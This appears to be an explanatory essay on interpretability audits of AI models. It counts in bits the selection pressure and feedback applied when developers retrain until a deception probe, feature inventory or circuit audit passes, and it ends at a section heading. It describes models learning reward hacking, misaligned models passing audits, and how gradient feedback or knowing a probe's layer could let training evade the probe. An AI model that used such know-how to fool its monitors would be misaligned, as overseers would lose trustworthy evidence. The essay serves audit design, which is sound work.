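# Selection pressure and information in interpretability audits, counted in bits

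## Interpretability audits, retraining and the bit

An interpretability audit is a search inside an AI model for signs of a bad property, such as a disposition to deceive. In ordinary testing, the tester gives the model questions or tasks and judges its answers. An interpretability auditor examines the numbers the model computes while producing an answer, hoping to find signs of a bad property that the answers don't show. Developers have begun to use such methods before releasing models. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (2026), the safety document that accompanies the model, Anthropic reported experimenting with several of them during its alignment assessment, which checks whether the model does what its developers intend.

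A language model breaks text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes each token through a stack of layers. At every layer, the model holds a list of numbers for each token, often thousands long, and the next layer takes that list as input and changes it. These numbers are the model's activations. Training fixes the model's parameters, but the model computes new activations for every input. Nobody assigns meanings to activations in advance, so an auditor needs a tool to make them readable. The audit signal is the tool's output about a model.

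### What an audit reports

The simplest audit signal is a probe score. A probe is a small classifier that takes in activations and puts out one number. In its linear form it multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the products and adds a constant:

s(x) = w·h(x)/κ + b

Here h(x) is the list of activations for transcript x, w holds the weights, b is the constant and κ is a fixed scale. *Telling FIBS* (2026), a study of probes for sabotage and deception, fits probes of this kind at six depths of a model, using transcripts labelled for falsehood. Fitting changes only w and b, not the language model. The fitted score is a log-odds, so a score of 2.3 on a new transcript means odds of about ten to one in favour of falsehood, going by the training transcripts. The reliability of such a score depends on the model. In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes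 to separate deceptive from honest arguments and got above 90% accuracy at best, but on models with 1.5 billion parameters their probes did no better than chance.

A sparse feature inventory lists the learned, human-labelled features that are active in a model. The features usually come from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to approximate each list of activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. People label each direction by looking at the text that activates it. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) used a dictionary with 64 times as many directions as the list has numbers, and a penalty that keeps most of the coefficients at zero. Their autoencoders left 1–15% of the variance in the activations unexplained.

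Auditors use an autoencoder instead of labeling individual neurons because most researchers have held that a typical neuron responds to several unrelated things, a view that is now disputed. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* reported in October 2026 that Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, an interpretability company, believes most neurons have one main function, based on a preliminary audit of one large model. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind replied that Cammarata's definition of a single-meaning neuron is too loose.

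*White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of Anthropic's work on its model Claude Mythos Preview, gives examples of what an inventory contains, with feature labels such as "strategic manipulation", "security bypass" and "avoiding suspicion". The auditor still has to reach a verdict from the labels. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) frames this as a yes/no question about whether a model's training data included toxic comments. Another language model simulates the decision-maker, who has to guess the answer from an explanation built from the one to five most important features.

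A circuit-level account describes which internal components produce a behaviour and how they connect. Marks and Rager's worked example is subject-verb agreement. After "The athlete that the managers like", the verb must agree with "athlete", not "managers". For each feature in a small language model, the researchers estimated how much the model's preference between the singular and plural verb would shift if the feature took its value from a matching sentence whose subject had the other number. Keeping only the large effects left a circuit of 86 nodes. Some of its features detect the number of the main subject and promote the matching verb form. Others detect the end of the relative clause, and the circuit uses them to carry the subject's number to that point.

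This explanation is easy to follow but incomplete. When the researchers replaced everything outside the circuit with average values, the circuit recovered about a fifth of the model's performance on the task (0.21, on a scale where the full model scores 1). An auditor with a similar circuit for lying would know something about how the model lies but could still be missing most of the mechanism.

### Retraining until the audit comes back clean

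Suppose the audit flags a model. The developer discards or retrains it, then audits the replacement. The developer repeats this until a model passes, so anyone who sees only the final report sees a clean audit.

If a model passes the first audit, the result comes from a model that the developer made without regard to the audit, but a model that passes after a series of failures exists because its predecessors failed.

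Developers have good reasons to work this way, since finding a fault does little good unless someone acts on it. Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* says that one benefit of detection is that researchers could remove misalignment by iterating, or even training, against their detectors, and that this is more useful when the detectors are more robust. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) uses interpretability to inspect post-training data and decide which behaviours the model should learn from it.

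In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors. One of them, Goodfire, will use its interpretability tools to monitor training runs and debug undesired behaviour, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes OpenAI's own researchers as the "primary audience" for the findings, although Goodfire will also publish what it learns. The researchers will use the findings to improve safety, according to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. This is a sensible use of an audit, and later OpenAI models will therefore depend on what earlier readings showed.

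A company can move quickly from detecting a behavior to training against it. In September, Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) presented probes that detect reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score by cheating. By early November the company had used a probe as a training signal. Booth's *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior* describes an experiment in which models got maths puzzles, a file of answers and an instruction not to open it. Under ordinary training they learned to open the file almost every time, so the researchers used a probe to penalize cheating. Goodfire says the technique sharply reduces the tendency to cheat, but has tested it only on models roughly 1/300th the size of the largest.

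MacDermott (2025), in *validating against a misalignment detector is very different*, works through an example of how much a clean result raises the chance that a model is aligned. Suppose a developer's methods produce 100 aligned models in every 1,000. The audit passes 90% of aligned models, and its false-clean rate, the probability that a misaligned model passes, is 10%. So 90 of the 100 aligned models pass, and so do 90 of the 900 misaligned ones. A first clean result therefore raises the chance that the model is aligned from 10% to 50%.

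If the first model fails, the developer can respond in two ways. One is an independent redraw, where the developer discards the model and trains another without using the audit's findings about the failure. The model that eventually passes is still a random pick from the models that pass, so the chance is still 50%, however many failures came before it. The other is guided search, where the developer uses earlier audit results to decide how to make the next model. The extreme version puts a penalty for failing the audit directly into the training objective.

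MacDermott assumes that for any misaligned model that fails the audit, there is another with almost the same parameters that is also misaligned but passes. Training can then satisfy the penalty with a small change, without making the model aligned. Nearly every model passes, and the chance that a passing model is aligned falls back to about 10%. MacDermott argues for this from intuition and doesn't claim to prove it, since nobody can be sure what path training would take.

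Many cases lie in between. If guided search raises the false-clean rate to 45% and aligned models pass as often as before, a clean result is still weak evidence of alignment, increasing its probability from the developer's initial 10% to 18%.

The false-clean rate can also change when nobody is optimizing against the audit. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) tested four interpretability techniques on 61 models deliberately trained to show some quirk. Within each family of models, the researchers matched how strongly the variants showed the quirk, but the variants still differed substantially in how readable they were, depending on the training method. So a developer who responds to a failed audit by switching training methods could get a clean result with the bad behaviour intact. Bad properties that arise by accident may not behave like planted quirks, but it would be risky to assume that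 an error rate measured on one batch of models holds for their replacements.

### Bits, entropy and divergence

The bit is a common unit for comparing how much a developer has selected with how much information an audit can provide. One bit is the amount of information that halves a set of equally likely possibilities. Suppose one of eight models has a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that some trigger sets off. Learning whether that model is among the first four leaves four candidates. A second question of that kind leaves two and a third leaves one, so finding the model takes three bits. Identifying one of N equally likely possibilities takes log₂ N bits, or just under 10 bits for a thousand possibilities.

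Entropy extends this to possibilities that aren't equally likely. It is the average number of bits needed to settle the matter:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

A fair coin flip has an entropy of 1 bit. If 10% of models are aligned, whether a given model is aligned has an entropy of 0.47 bits. If 1% are, the entropy is 0.08 bits. When entropy is low, guessing the more common outcome is usually right, but the rare outcome can still be important.

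Mutual information is the average amount by which learning one variable reduces the entropy of another. In MacDermott's example, the entropy before the audit is 0.47 bits. A model passes 18% of the time, which raises its chance of alignment to 50% and the entropy to 1 bit. It fails the other 82% of the time, which lowers its chance of alignment to 1.2% and the entropy to about 0.10 bits. The average entropy after the audit is 0.26 bits, so the mutual information between verdict and alignment is 0.21 bits. The reduction comes from the failures, which show that a model is almost certainly misaligned. If the penalty is in the training objective and every model passes, the mutual information is zero.

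KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. For a new distribution P and an old one Q,

D(P‖Q) = Σ P log₂(P/Q)

If Q is uniform over eight models and P is uniform over two of them, each of those two is four times as likely under P as under Q, so the divergence is 2 bits. The order of the distributions matters. Raising the chance of alignment from 10% to 50% gives a divergence of 0.74 bits, while the reverse change gives 0.53 bits.

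Many machine learning papers use the natural logarithm in these formulas, which gives results in nats instead of bits. One bit is about 0.69 nats, so 0.74 bits is about 0.51 nats.

### Four quantities in one unit

Reading width is the number of bits needed to write down one audit reading, whether or not those bits relate to the property of interest. A probe score recorded at 256 levels has a width of 8 bits, and a pass or fail result has a width of 1 bit.

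Relevant information is the mutual information between the reading and the property the audit is meant to detect. It can be far smaller than the reading's width. For example, MacDermott's verdict takes one bit to write down but carries 0.21 bits about alignment. Relevant information also cannot exceed the entropy of the property, so a reading of any length carries at most one bit about a yes/no question.

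Feedback is the part of the readings that reaches the person or process choosing the next model. An outside auditor who records many readings but tells the developer only "pass" or "fail" gives at most one bit of feedback per round. An interpretability team that debugs alongside the developer's researchers can give much more. Holding a measure back has its own value, since the developer's ability to measure alignment depends on what it leaves out of training, as *when is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply to MacDermott, points out.

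Selection is choosing among models, or changing a model, according to the audit result. It is measured as the KL divergence from the reference distribution, which is the distribution of models the developer would have produced had it ignored the audit. Keeping only the 18% of models that pass MacDermott's audit amounts to about 2.5 bits of selection. Of these, 0.74 bits improve the mix of aligned and misaligned models, and the rest mostly favour the misaligned models that happen to pass.

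The general worry about measures that become targets is called Goodhart's law. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) quotes Charles Goodhart's 1975 observation that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". Overoptimization is the stage at which a proxy score keeps rising while the quality it stands for stalls or falls.

A clean audit result stops distinguishing good models from bad ones when bad models pass as often as good ones, because a pass then doesn't change the odds that a model is good. How much selection a developer can apply before this happens depends partly on feedback, since independent redraws can add up to many bits of selection without changing the rate at which bad models pass (the false-clean rate).

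## Counting selection in bits

Researchers count selection in several ways, which can give different numbers of bits for the same audit. A count can measure how unlikely a result was, how far a choice moved the distribution of models, or how much an observer could learn about the audit from seeing which model the developer chose. MacDermott's audit, which 18% of models pass, is a convenient test case because all its probabilities are given.

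### The probability of doing at least as well

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI alignment, proposed a measure of "optimization power" in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008). It needs a ranking of the possible outcomes, and a default distribution that describes how likely each outcome would be if nothing were steering towards the top of the ranking. The measure is the negative logarithm of the probability of doing at least as well by default:

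bits = −log₂ P(an outcome at least this good)

The review *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) gives the example of getting the second-best of eight outcomes. If all eight are equally likely by default, the chance of doing at least that well is 1/4, which corresponds to 2 bits.

For an audit, the number of bits depends on how models are ranked. If passing models rank above failing ones, a passing model is in the top 18% and counts for 2.47 bits. If aligned models rank above misaligned ones, and 10% of models are aligned, an aligned model counts for 3.32 bits and a misaligned one for zero, since every model is at least as good. Half of the models that pass are aligned, so passing models average 1.66 bits. This slightly overstates the audit's effect, because a model picked at random already averages 0.33 bits.

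An early commenter on Yudkowsky's post objected that the measure ignores the number of trials and so doesn't distinguish a clever search from a long one. A developer who redraws blindly and one who uses the audit to guide the search could therefore reach the same number of bits with very different false-clean rates. Another commenter compared the measure to a p-value. If every real optimizer would achieve at least 100 bits, a 10-bit outcome is evidence against an optimizer, even though chance alone would produce a result that good only once in 1,024 tries. So an outsider who sees a surprisingly clean audit can't tell from the bits alone whether the developer selected for it.

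The default distribution is a bigger problem. A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* argued that finding it is essentially the whole difficulty. For an audit, the default is the reference distribution, and a developer rarely trains enough models from it to estimate a pass rate. If the true pass rate were 18%, a developer who trained five such models would see no passes 37% of the time.

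A ranking also leaves out how much better one outcome is than another. Coming second out of three should presumably count for more if second place is nearly as good as first. The review considered replacing probabilities with shares of expected utility above the worst outcome, but anyone could then shrink the count towards zero by adding a terrible outcome that never happens. It also considered alignment researcher John Wentworth's approach, which converts utilities into a probability distribution. The difference in bits between two actions is then the difference in their expected utility, so writing the same utilities on a scale twice as large doubles the bits.

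Scott Garrabrant has suggested counting the smallest change to the default distribution, measured by KL divergence, that would achieve at least as high an expected utility. If an aligned model is worth 1 and a misaligned model 0, MacDermott's audit gets 0.53 bits by this method instead of 0.74, because Garrabrant puts the default distribution first in the divergence.

### Keeping only what passes

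A developer who keeps only passing models needs no ranking beyond pass and fail. Conditioning on a pass multiplies the probability of every passing model by the same factor, 1/P(pass), and sets the rest to zero. KL divergence averages the logarithm of that factor, so

selection = log₂(1/P(pass))

A pass rate of one half gives 1 bit, and a pass rate of one in a thousand gives about 10 bits. The formula also gives the minimum selection needed to guarantee a pass. A procedure that guarantees a pass and also favours some passing models over others is further from the reference distribution.

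The formula uses the pass rate, not the number of failures. At an 18% pass rate, a developer who redraws until the audit is clean needs 5.6 attempts on average, but applies 2.47 bits of selection whether it takes two attempts or forty.

Selection can also be gradual. *Selection As Noisy Channel*, an essay on natural selection, describes selection as reweighting, which multiplies each type's share of the population by its fitness and then rescales the shares to add up to one. This is the same operation as updating a belief by Bayes' theorem, and an audit that discards every failure is the special case where fitness is 1 or 0. The essay draws on a 1957 result by the biologist J. B. S. Haldane. In the simplest genetic models, when a favoured gene variant spreads from an initial share p₀ to the whole population, the accumulated shortfall in the population's growth is −ln p₀ nats. Weaker selection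 causes a smaller shortfall per generation but takes more generations, so the total stays the same.

An auditor can underestimate selection by adding up the KL divergences between successive rounds, because they do not sum to the divergence from the starting distribution. Suppose one model in eight would pass at the start, and in each round the developer gives passing models twice the weight of failing ones. The share of passing models eventually grows from 1/8 to nearly 1, which puts the final distribution about 3 bits from the starting one. The divergences between successive rounds add up to only 0.43 bits, so a developer who logged only those changes would report about a seventh of the selection.

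### Choosing from a fixed set of candidates

Sometimes a developer trains a fixed number of models and picks one. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained language models with rewards decided by coin flips, to find out how much a model could improve without feedback on which answers were correct. Picking the best of several runs by checking the answers would reintroduce some of that feedback, so they needed to count the information in such a choice.

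Their "selection bits" lemma limits how much. Let C be the list of N candidates, V the verifier that judges them, K the number of the chosen candidate, and C_K the chosen candidate itself. Write I for mutual information and H for entropy, with everything after the bar already known. Then

I(V; C_K | C) ≤ I(V; K | C) ≤ H(K | C) ≤ log₂ N

The proof has three steps. For someone who already has the list, the number K determines the chosen candidate, so the candidate can't contain more information about the verifier than K does. K can't contain more information about the verifier than its own entropy. The entropy of a number with N possible values is at most log₂ N. The same bound applies when the verifier is an audit, so choosing one of eight models conveys at most 3 bits about the audit, and choosing one of 16 conveys at most 4.

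The lemma covers only the choice. Mao and colleagues point out that it excludes whatever a researcher reveals by reporting the full scores, and any earlier use of the verifier to decide how to run the training. A developer who chose a training recipe because its first model audited well has already used bits that log₂ N doesn't count.

When a developer redraws models until one passes, N is not fixed, so the last step of the proof fails. The entropy of K, the index of the first passing model, still gives a limit. With an 18% pass rate, this entropy is 3.8 bits. Adding up the verdicts gives the same total, since the developer receives 5.6 verdicts on average and each carries an average of 0.68 bits. This total measures feedback and is larger than the 2.47 bits by which the procedure moves the distribution of models.

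### Best of n

In best-of-n sampling, a developer draws n candidates independently, scores them all and keeps the highest. Developers mostly use it on a model's answers, but the arithmetic is the same for whole models. Researchers long used a simple formula for the KL divergence between the winner's distribution and that of a single draw, in nats:

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

The formula can be derived from ranks. Let u be a candidate's position in the reference distribution of scores, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. A single draw is equally likely to fall anywhere in that range. The best of n falls below u only if all n candidates do, which has probability uⁿ, so its density at u is n·uⁿ⁻¹. The divergence is the average of ln(n·uⁿ⁻¹) under that density. Since ln u averages −1/n under the same density, the divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n.

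For n = 16 this gives 2.77 − 0.94 = 1.84 nats, or about 2.65 bits, well below the 4 bits from the lemma. Keeping only models from the top sixteenth of the distribution would take 4 bits, but the best of 16 falls outside the top sixteenth 36% of the time.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that the formula is only an upper bound. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one of which scores higher. Best-of-n returns the worse output only if all n draws produce it, which happens with probability 1/2ⁿ. The divergence never exceeds 1 bit, but the formula keeps growing with n. With 16 draws, the true divergence is 0.9997 bits, while the formula gives 2.65.

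The formula is accurate when repeated draws almost never produce the same output. Beirami and colleagues show that if no output has a probability above δ, the error is at most 2n(n − 1)δ nats. For 16 draws, this bound guarantees an error below 0.01 nats if no output has a probability above about 1 in 48,000. Long answers often meet this condition.

Ties have a similar effect to repeated outputs. If MacDermott's audit returns only pass or fail, and the developer chooses at random among the passing models, taking the best of 16 moves the distribution by 2.13 bits. That is also less than the 2.47 bits for redrawing until a model passes, because about 4% of the time none of the 16 passes and the developer must take one that failed.

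### KL divergence as a training budget

Reinforcement learning changes the model itself. The trainer samples responses, scores them and adjusts the parameters so that high-scoring responses become more likely. To stop the model from drifting too far, trainers usually subtract a penalty for its KL divergence from a reference model, typically a frozen copy of the starting model:

maximize E[r] − β·KL(π‖π_ref)

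Here r is the score, π is the trained model's distribution of responses, π_ref is the reference model's, and β sets the penalty for drifting from π_ref. If training could reach any distribution, the best one would be π_ref with each response's probability multiplied by exp(r/β) and then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1. Suppose r is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. A large β then leaves the distribution almost unchanged. With β = 0.5, the probability of a passing response rises by a factor of about 7.4 relative to a failing one. This raises an 18% pass rate to 62%, with a KL divergence of 0.68 bits from π_ref. As β approaches zero, the pass rate approaches 100% and the divergence approaches 2.47 bits, the same as for keeping only the responses that pass.

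Another version of the problem sets a hard limit on the divergence, which *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) calls an "information budget". If scores are normally distributed, a budget of K nats can raise the average score by at most √(2K) standard deviations, by the inequality that *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) uses for its own "divergence budget". Best-of-16 has a divergence of 1.84 nats, so it can raise the average by at most 1.92 standard deviations, and the actual gain is 1.77. Best-of-n therefore comes close to the largest gain its divergence allows, and theorists can compare it directly with reinforcement learning, as *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) does using the best-of-n bound.

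The divergence is fairly easy to estimate when both models are available. The developer samples the trained model's responses to a set of prompts, takes the logarithm of how many times more probable each response is under the trained model than under the reference, and averages the results. This per-response average isn't comparable to 2.47 bits of selection among models, because a single training run yields one model and doesn't show which other models it could have produced.

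The usual reference, a frozen copy of the starting model, is also wrong for counting selection by an audit. Comparing the trained model with it measures all the change from training, including what the model learned from its ordinary task. To isolate the audit's part, the developer would need a second model trained in the same way but without the audit score. For a large model, that means paying for an extra training run.

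*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) applies the same KL measure to training, best-of-n selection and rewritten prompts. Limiting a prompt's length doesn't limit divergence, because even one line of instructions can change a model's behaviour a great deal. A developer who fixes a failed audit by editing the system prompt (the standing instructions given to a model) may therefore have applied more selection than the size of the edit suggests.

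### When the trainer can differentiate the score

A trainer can use an audit score in two quite different ways. In standard reinforcement learning, the score is a single number for each response. Mao and colleagues describe it as a weight on the direction in parameter space that makes the sampled response more likely. The model and the response determine that direction, and the score determines only how far to move along it and whether forwards or backwards.

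This description assumes that the score has no direct dependence on the model's parameters. A probe score does have one, because the model's parameters determine the activations that the probe reads. The trainer can ignore this and treat the score as a plain number, or can differentiate through the probe, which adds a second term to the gradient:

∇J = E[r·∇log π] + E[∇r]

The new term, ∇r, has one entry per parameter, so a model with a billion parameters gets a billion numbers at each step. Together, these numbers give the direction in which a small change to the parameters would raise or lower the score fastest.

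Most of those numbers don't come from the audit, though. For a linear probe, the derivative of the score with respect to the activations is the probe's list of weights divided by a constant. The rest of the calculation is how the parameters affect the activations, which the trainer could work out without any probe. If the list has 4,096 weights stored at 16 bits each, differentiating can disclose up to 65,536 bits about the audit. The first step may disclose all of these bits, in which case later steps repeat the same weights.

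A developer who is told only pass or fail would need at least 65,536 rounds to learn the weights to that precision. A rough estimate might be enough to evade the probe, and could take far fewer rounds. Still, the two methods give the developer very different amounts of feedback, even if both move the model by the same KL divergence.

### How a few bits can have large effects

Selection that uses few bits can still carry a large risk. Mao and colleagues warn that their lemma doesn't limit how much better the chosen run can be, since one bit is enough to choose between a perfect candidate and a poor one. In one of their experiments, they trained a model eight times with random rewards, starting from a checkpoint with 13.5% accuracy on arithmetic problems. The eight runs ended at about 40% on average, but the best reached 77.5%. Reporting only the best run would have raised the result by about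 37 percentage points over the average, with at most 3 bits of selection.

Many bits of selection can also add little value. A commenter on *How to measure optimisation power* imagined a problem whose solutions have values between 0 and 1, with half of them worth at least 0.99. One bit of selection gets a solution worth at least 0.99, and another 100 bits can add no more than 0.01.

The effect of selection depends on where the errors in the score are. Wahi notes that a small change can concentrate probability on a flaw near the starting point, while a large change may go in directions where the score is accurate. In a production system Wahi describes, a prompt edit raised an AI judge's approval rate for the system's reasoning from 23.1% to 80.0%. That rise requires a divergence of only about 1 bit. The edit had made the system adopt the judge's preferred vocabulary, but the system's precision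 in finding defects didn't change.

The margin is similarly small with MacDermott's numbers. Redrawing until a model passes the audit takes 2.47 bits and gives a 50% chance that the model is aligned. Training in which every model passes but only 10% are aligned could take as little as 3.0 bits, so about half a bit more selection might make a useful audit worthless.

Wentworth asked how many extra bits of optimization a system can gain by observing one more bit about its environment, and conjectured that the answer was at most one. In his setup, a system receives a random goal, chooses an action and produces an outcome. The bits of optimization are the most that anyone could learn about the goal from the outcome. This is a mutual information, so it differs from both Yudkowsky's count and KL divergence.

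The conjecture holds in the simplest case. Suppose the outcome is 0 if the action matches a hidden coin flip and 1 if it doesn't. A system has no control over the outcome unless it can observe the coin, which gives it full control, so one observed bit yields one bit of optimization.

Wentworth then found a counterexample, building on suggestions from Yair Halberstadt. A system can send a million-bit message, but it must also enter a random 50-bit password, and if the password is wrong, the outcome is zero whatever the message says. A system that has seen the password controls all million bits, while one that has to guess succeeds about once in 10¹⁵ attempts and so controls roughly a billionth of a bit on average. Fifty bits of observation therefore multiply the system's control by about 2⁵⁰. Wentworth suspected that the best possible gain grows roughly exponentially with the number of bits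 observed, but left the exact limit open.

The counterexample works because the environment already contains a lock, and not every audit does. But it shows that capping the bits of feedback doesn't necessarily cap the developer's ability to evade the audit at the same number. For example, telling a developer which of a model's 64 layers a probe reads takes only 6 bits, but that could make the probe useless if training can easily move the signs of deception to another layer.

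### One audit under four procedures

For MacDermott's audit, the count depends on what the developer does with the result. The table gives selection, except where it mentions feedback.

| Procedure | Quantity | Unit and amount | Information needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One check | Shift in the distribution of models that reach the reader | 0 bits if the developer publishes the result either way; 2.47 bits if only a pass gets published | Whether a failure would have become public |
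| Redraw until clean | log₂(1/P(pass)) | 2.47 bits, however many attempts it takes; feedback averages 3.8 bits | The pass rate among models made without regard to the audit |
| Best of 16 | KL divergence of the winner from a single draw | At most 1.84 nats (2.65 bits) for a graded score; 2.13 bits for pass or fail | The true number of candidates for the upper limit; the pass rate as well for the pass/fail figure |
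| Direct training on the score | KL divergence of the model's responses from those of a model trained without the score | Nats per response, divided by 0.693 to give bits; the pass rate among models doesn't determine the amount | Response probabilities under both models, which takes a second training run; for feedback, whether the trainer differentiated through the score |

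## How much a probe score, a feature inventory and a circuit account can carry

A probe score might take 8 bits to write down, while a list of the features active over a 1,000-token transcript can take a million. But no reading can give more than one bit of information about a yes/no question, such as whether a model is deceptive.

### One question at a 5% base rate

Suppose 5% of a developer's models are deceptive. The uncertainty about any one of them is

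−0.05 log₂ 0.05 − 0.95 log₂ 0.95 = 0.216 + 0.070 = 0.286 bits

This is the most that any audit signal can convey about the property on average.

Now suppose a probe with a fixed threshold flags 95% of deceptive models and 1% of honest ones. In a batch of 10,000 models, 500 are deceptive and the probe flags 475 of them, along with 95 of the 9,500 honest models. Of the 570 flagged models, 83.3% are deceptive, which leaves 0.650 bits of uncertainty about each. Of the 9,430 that pass, only 25 are deceptive (0.27%), which leaves 0.0265 bits. The relevant information is the starting uncertainty minus the average of what remains:

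0.286 − (0.057 × 0.650 + 0.943 × 0.0265) = 0.286 − 0.062 = 0.224 bits

So a one-bit pass/fail result already gives 78% of the possible information about this question, and a reading thousands of bits long could add at most 0.062 bits.

This is a very good probe, though. A probe that flags 90% of deceptive models and 10% of honest ones conveys only 0.115 bits, because the 950 honest models it flags outnumber the 450 deceptive ones. A richer signal could add at most 0.171 bits to that.

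A probe scores individual transcripts. An auditor who scores 1,000 transcripts from one model has 8,000 bits of readings, but if the probe can't detect that model's way of deceiving, it will probably fail on most of them. The relevant information therefore soon levels off, even though each transcript adds another 8 bits to the width.

### Writing down a feature inventory

In a sparse autoencoder, an encoder turns a list of activations h into one number per feature, and a decoder rebuilds the activations from those numbers:

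f = ReLU(W_enc h + b_enc), ĥ = W_dec f + b_dec

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training minimizes the squared difference between h and ĥ, plus the penalty that keeps most features at zero.

Suppose the dictionary has 65,536 features and 64 of them are active on a token. Naming one feature takes 16 bits, so naming all 64 one after another takes 1,024. But the order doesn't matter, and 64 features can come in 64! orders, which is worth 296 bits. The active set therefore takes

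log₂ C(65,536, 64) ≈ 728 bits

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. Recording how strongly each feature is active, at 7 bits apiece, adds 448 bits and brings the total to 1,176 per token.

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, use this kind of count to judge the autoencoder itself. They draw on the minimum description length principle, which Jorma Rissanen introduced in 1978. As *Minimum Description Length Revisited* (2019) puts it, the best explanation of some data is the one that gives the shortest description of it. Imagine sending a model's activations to a friend. The sender transmits the decoder once, and then only the active features for each token. If L₀ features out of D are active and each strength takes B bits, the cost per token is at most about

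L₀ (B + log₂ D)

This formula gives 1,405 bits per token for a public autoencoder on the small language model GPT-2, with 65 of 25,000 features active and 7 bits for each active feature's strength. Sending the 768 raw activations at the same precision takes 5,376 bits. The comparison somewhat favors the autoencoder, because it recovers only 93% of the variance. But the formula also includes bits for the order of the features, and leaving those out lowers the autoencoder's total to roughly 1,100 bits.

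The opposite extreme is a dictionary with its own entry for every possible 128-token text, so only one feature is active at a time. The formula from Ayonrinde and colleagues gives 2,006 bits for this dictionary. They report 13,993 because they multiplied the 7 bits by log₂ D instead of adding them. Their conclusion that a dictionary can be too sparse to be a good description still holds, because 2,006 is more than 1,405.

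Suppose, for example, that two concepts, A and B, are each present 10% of the time, independently. A dictionary with one feature for each has 0.20 features active on average and takes 0.938 bits to transmit. A dictionary with three features, for "A only", "B only" and "both", has 0.19 active on average but takes 0.954 bits. Minimizing the number of active features therefore selects the second dictionary, even though its description is longer. When Ayonrinde and colleagues trained autoencoders on images of handwritten digits, the sparsest ones learned features that looked like whole digits from the training set, the densest learned small fragments, and the one with the shortest description learned pen strokes that several digits share.

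If feature splitting gives a dictionary thirty features for deception, each for a different setting, an auditor who checks only the most obvious one can miss the rest.

Counting dictionary entries also overstates how many features a model uses. In *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025) calculate each feature's share of the total activation, take the entropy of those shares, and convert it into an effective number of features. Four features with shares of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8 have an entropy of 1.75 bits, so they count as 2^1.75, or about 3.4 features. In toy networks whose true features were known, the measure had a correlation of 0.94 with the degree of overlap between features.

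### How much of the inventory survives

All of these counts measure how well a dictionary describes activations. The one property an auditor cares about could easily be missing from that description.

One such part is the reconstruction error. A property can vary between models without accounting for much of the variance in their activations, so recovering 93% of the variance doesn't guarantee recovering 93% of the relevant information. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels and Smith, 2024) found that a linear map from the original activations predicts about half of the error itself and over 90% of its size, which means that much of the error isn't random noise. The half that a linear map can't predict seems to contain fewer features the dictionary hasn't learned than the other half does, but it still causes a proportional share of the drop in performance when researchers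 run a model on reconstructed activations.

Features can also be missing. An autoencoder gains little from learning a concept that rarely appears in its training text, and *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) proposes training specialized autoencoders because ordinary ones represent rare concepts poorly. This is a problem for audits because deception would be one of these rare concepts in a model that deceives only in unusual circumstances. Reconstruction alone also can't reliably separate two features that always occur together in the training data, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out. If every example of deception in the data is also role-play, the dictionary may have a single feature for both.

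Developers of feature catalogues usually label features automatically, by having a language model summarize the texts that activate each feature most. These labels may not match what the features do. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* examined features that GPT-2 uses to complete sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17". One feature responds most to the larger years in passages full of dates, which suggests the label "greater than", but its measured effect was to promote large numbers mostly regardless of the starting year. For a war that began in a year ending in 90, it could promote 62. Goodfire suggests that the mismatch may arise because the measurement isolates the feature from the others it normally works with.

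It isn't clear how often labels are wrong, but we can calculate how much information a given error rate would lose. Suppose a feature is active in every deceptive model and in no honest one. With a correct label, it conveys all 0.286 bits. If its label is misleading one time in five, and the auditor ignores the feature in those cases, the false-clean rate is 20% and the inventory conveys 0.206 bits. The width is still 728 bits per token.

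Finally, the list of active features may change even when the text's meaning doesn't. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, attacked the inputs of five small open models with paraphrases and compared the 20 most active features before and after. When a single word was replaced with a synonym, roughly 11 to 18 of the 20 remained, depending on the model and the dictionary. When a language model rewrote the whole sentence, about 5 to 14 remained. In one example, features about growing a pathogen gave way to features about workplace culture, so an auditor going by the features would have blocked the original request and allowed the paraphrase.

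Some of this instability comes from the model. GPT-2 changed its next-token prediction for 21% of the single-synonym edits, and a faithful inventory should change when the model's computation does. Ladner and Althoff showed that retraining an autoencoder with such attacks in mind brings it much closer to the model. Even then, only 2 or 3 of the top 20 features were guaranteed to stay in place.

*Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2025) compared sparse autoencoders with a hand-built dictionary on a task in which GPT-2 reads "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to" and should answer "Mary". Researchers already understood this task well enough to build the dictionary from the relevant attributes. Some recent types of autoencoder, when trained on text from the task, worked about as well as the hand-built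 dictionary for editing what the model represented. The method depends on knowing which attributes matter, and an auditor looking for an unfamiliar kind of deception doesn't know that.

### Counting a circuit

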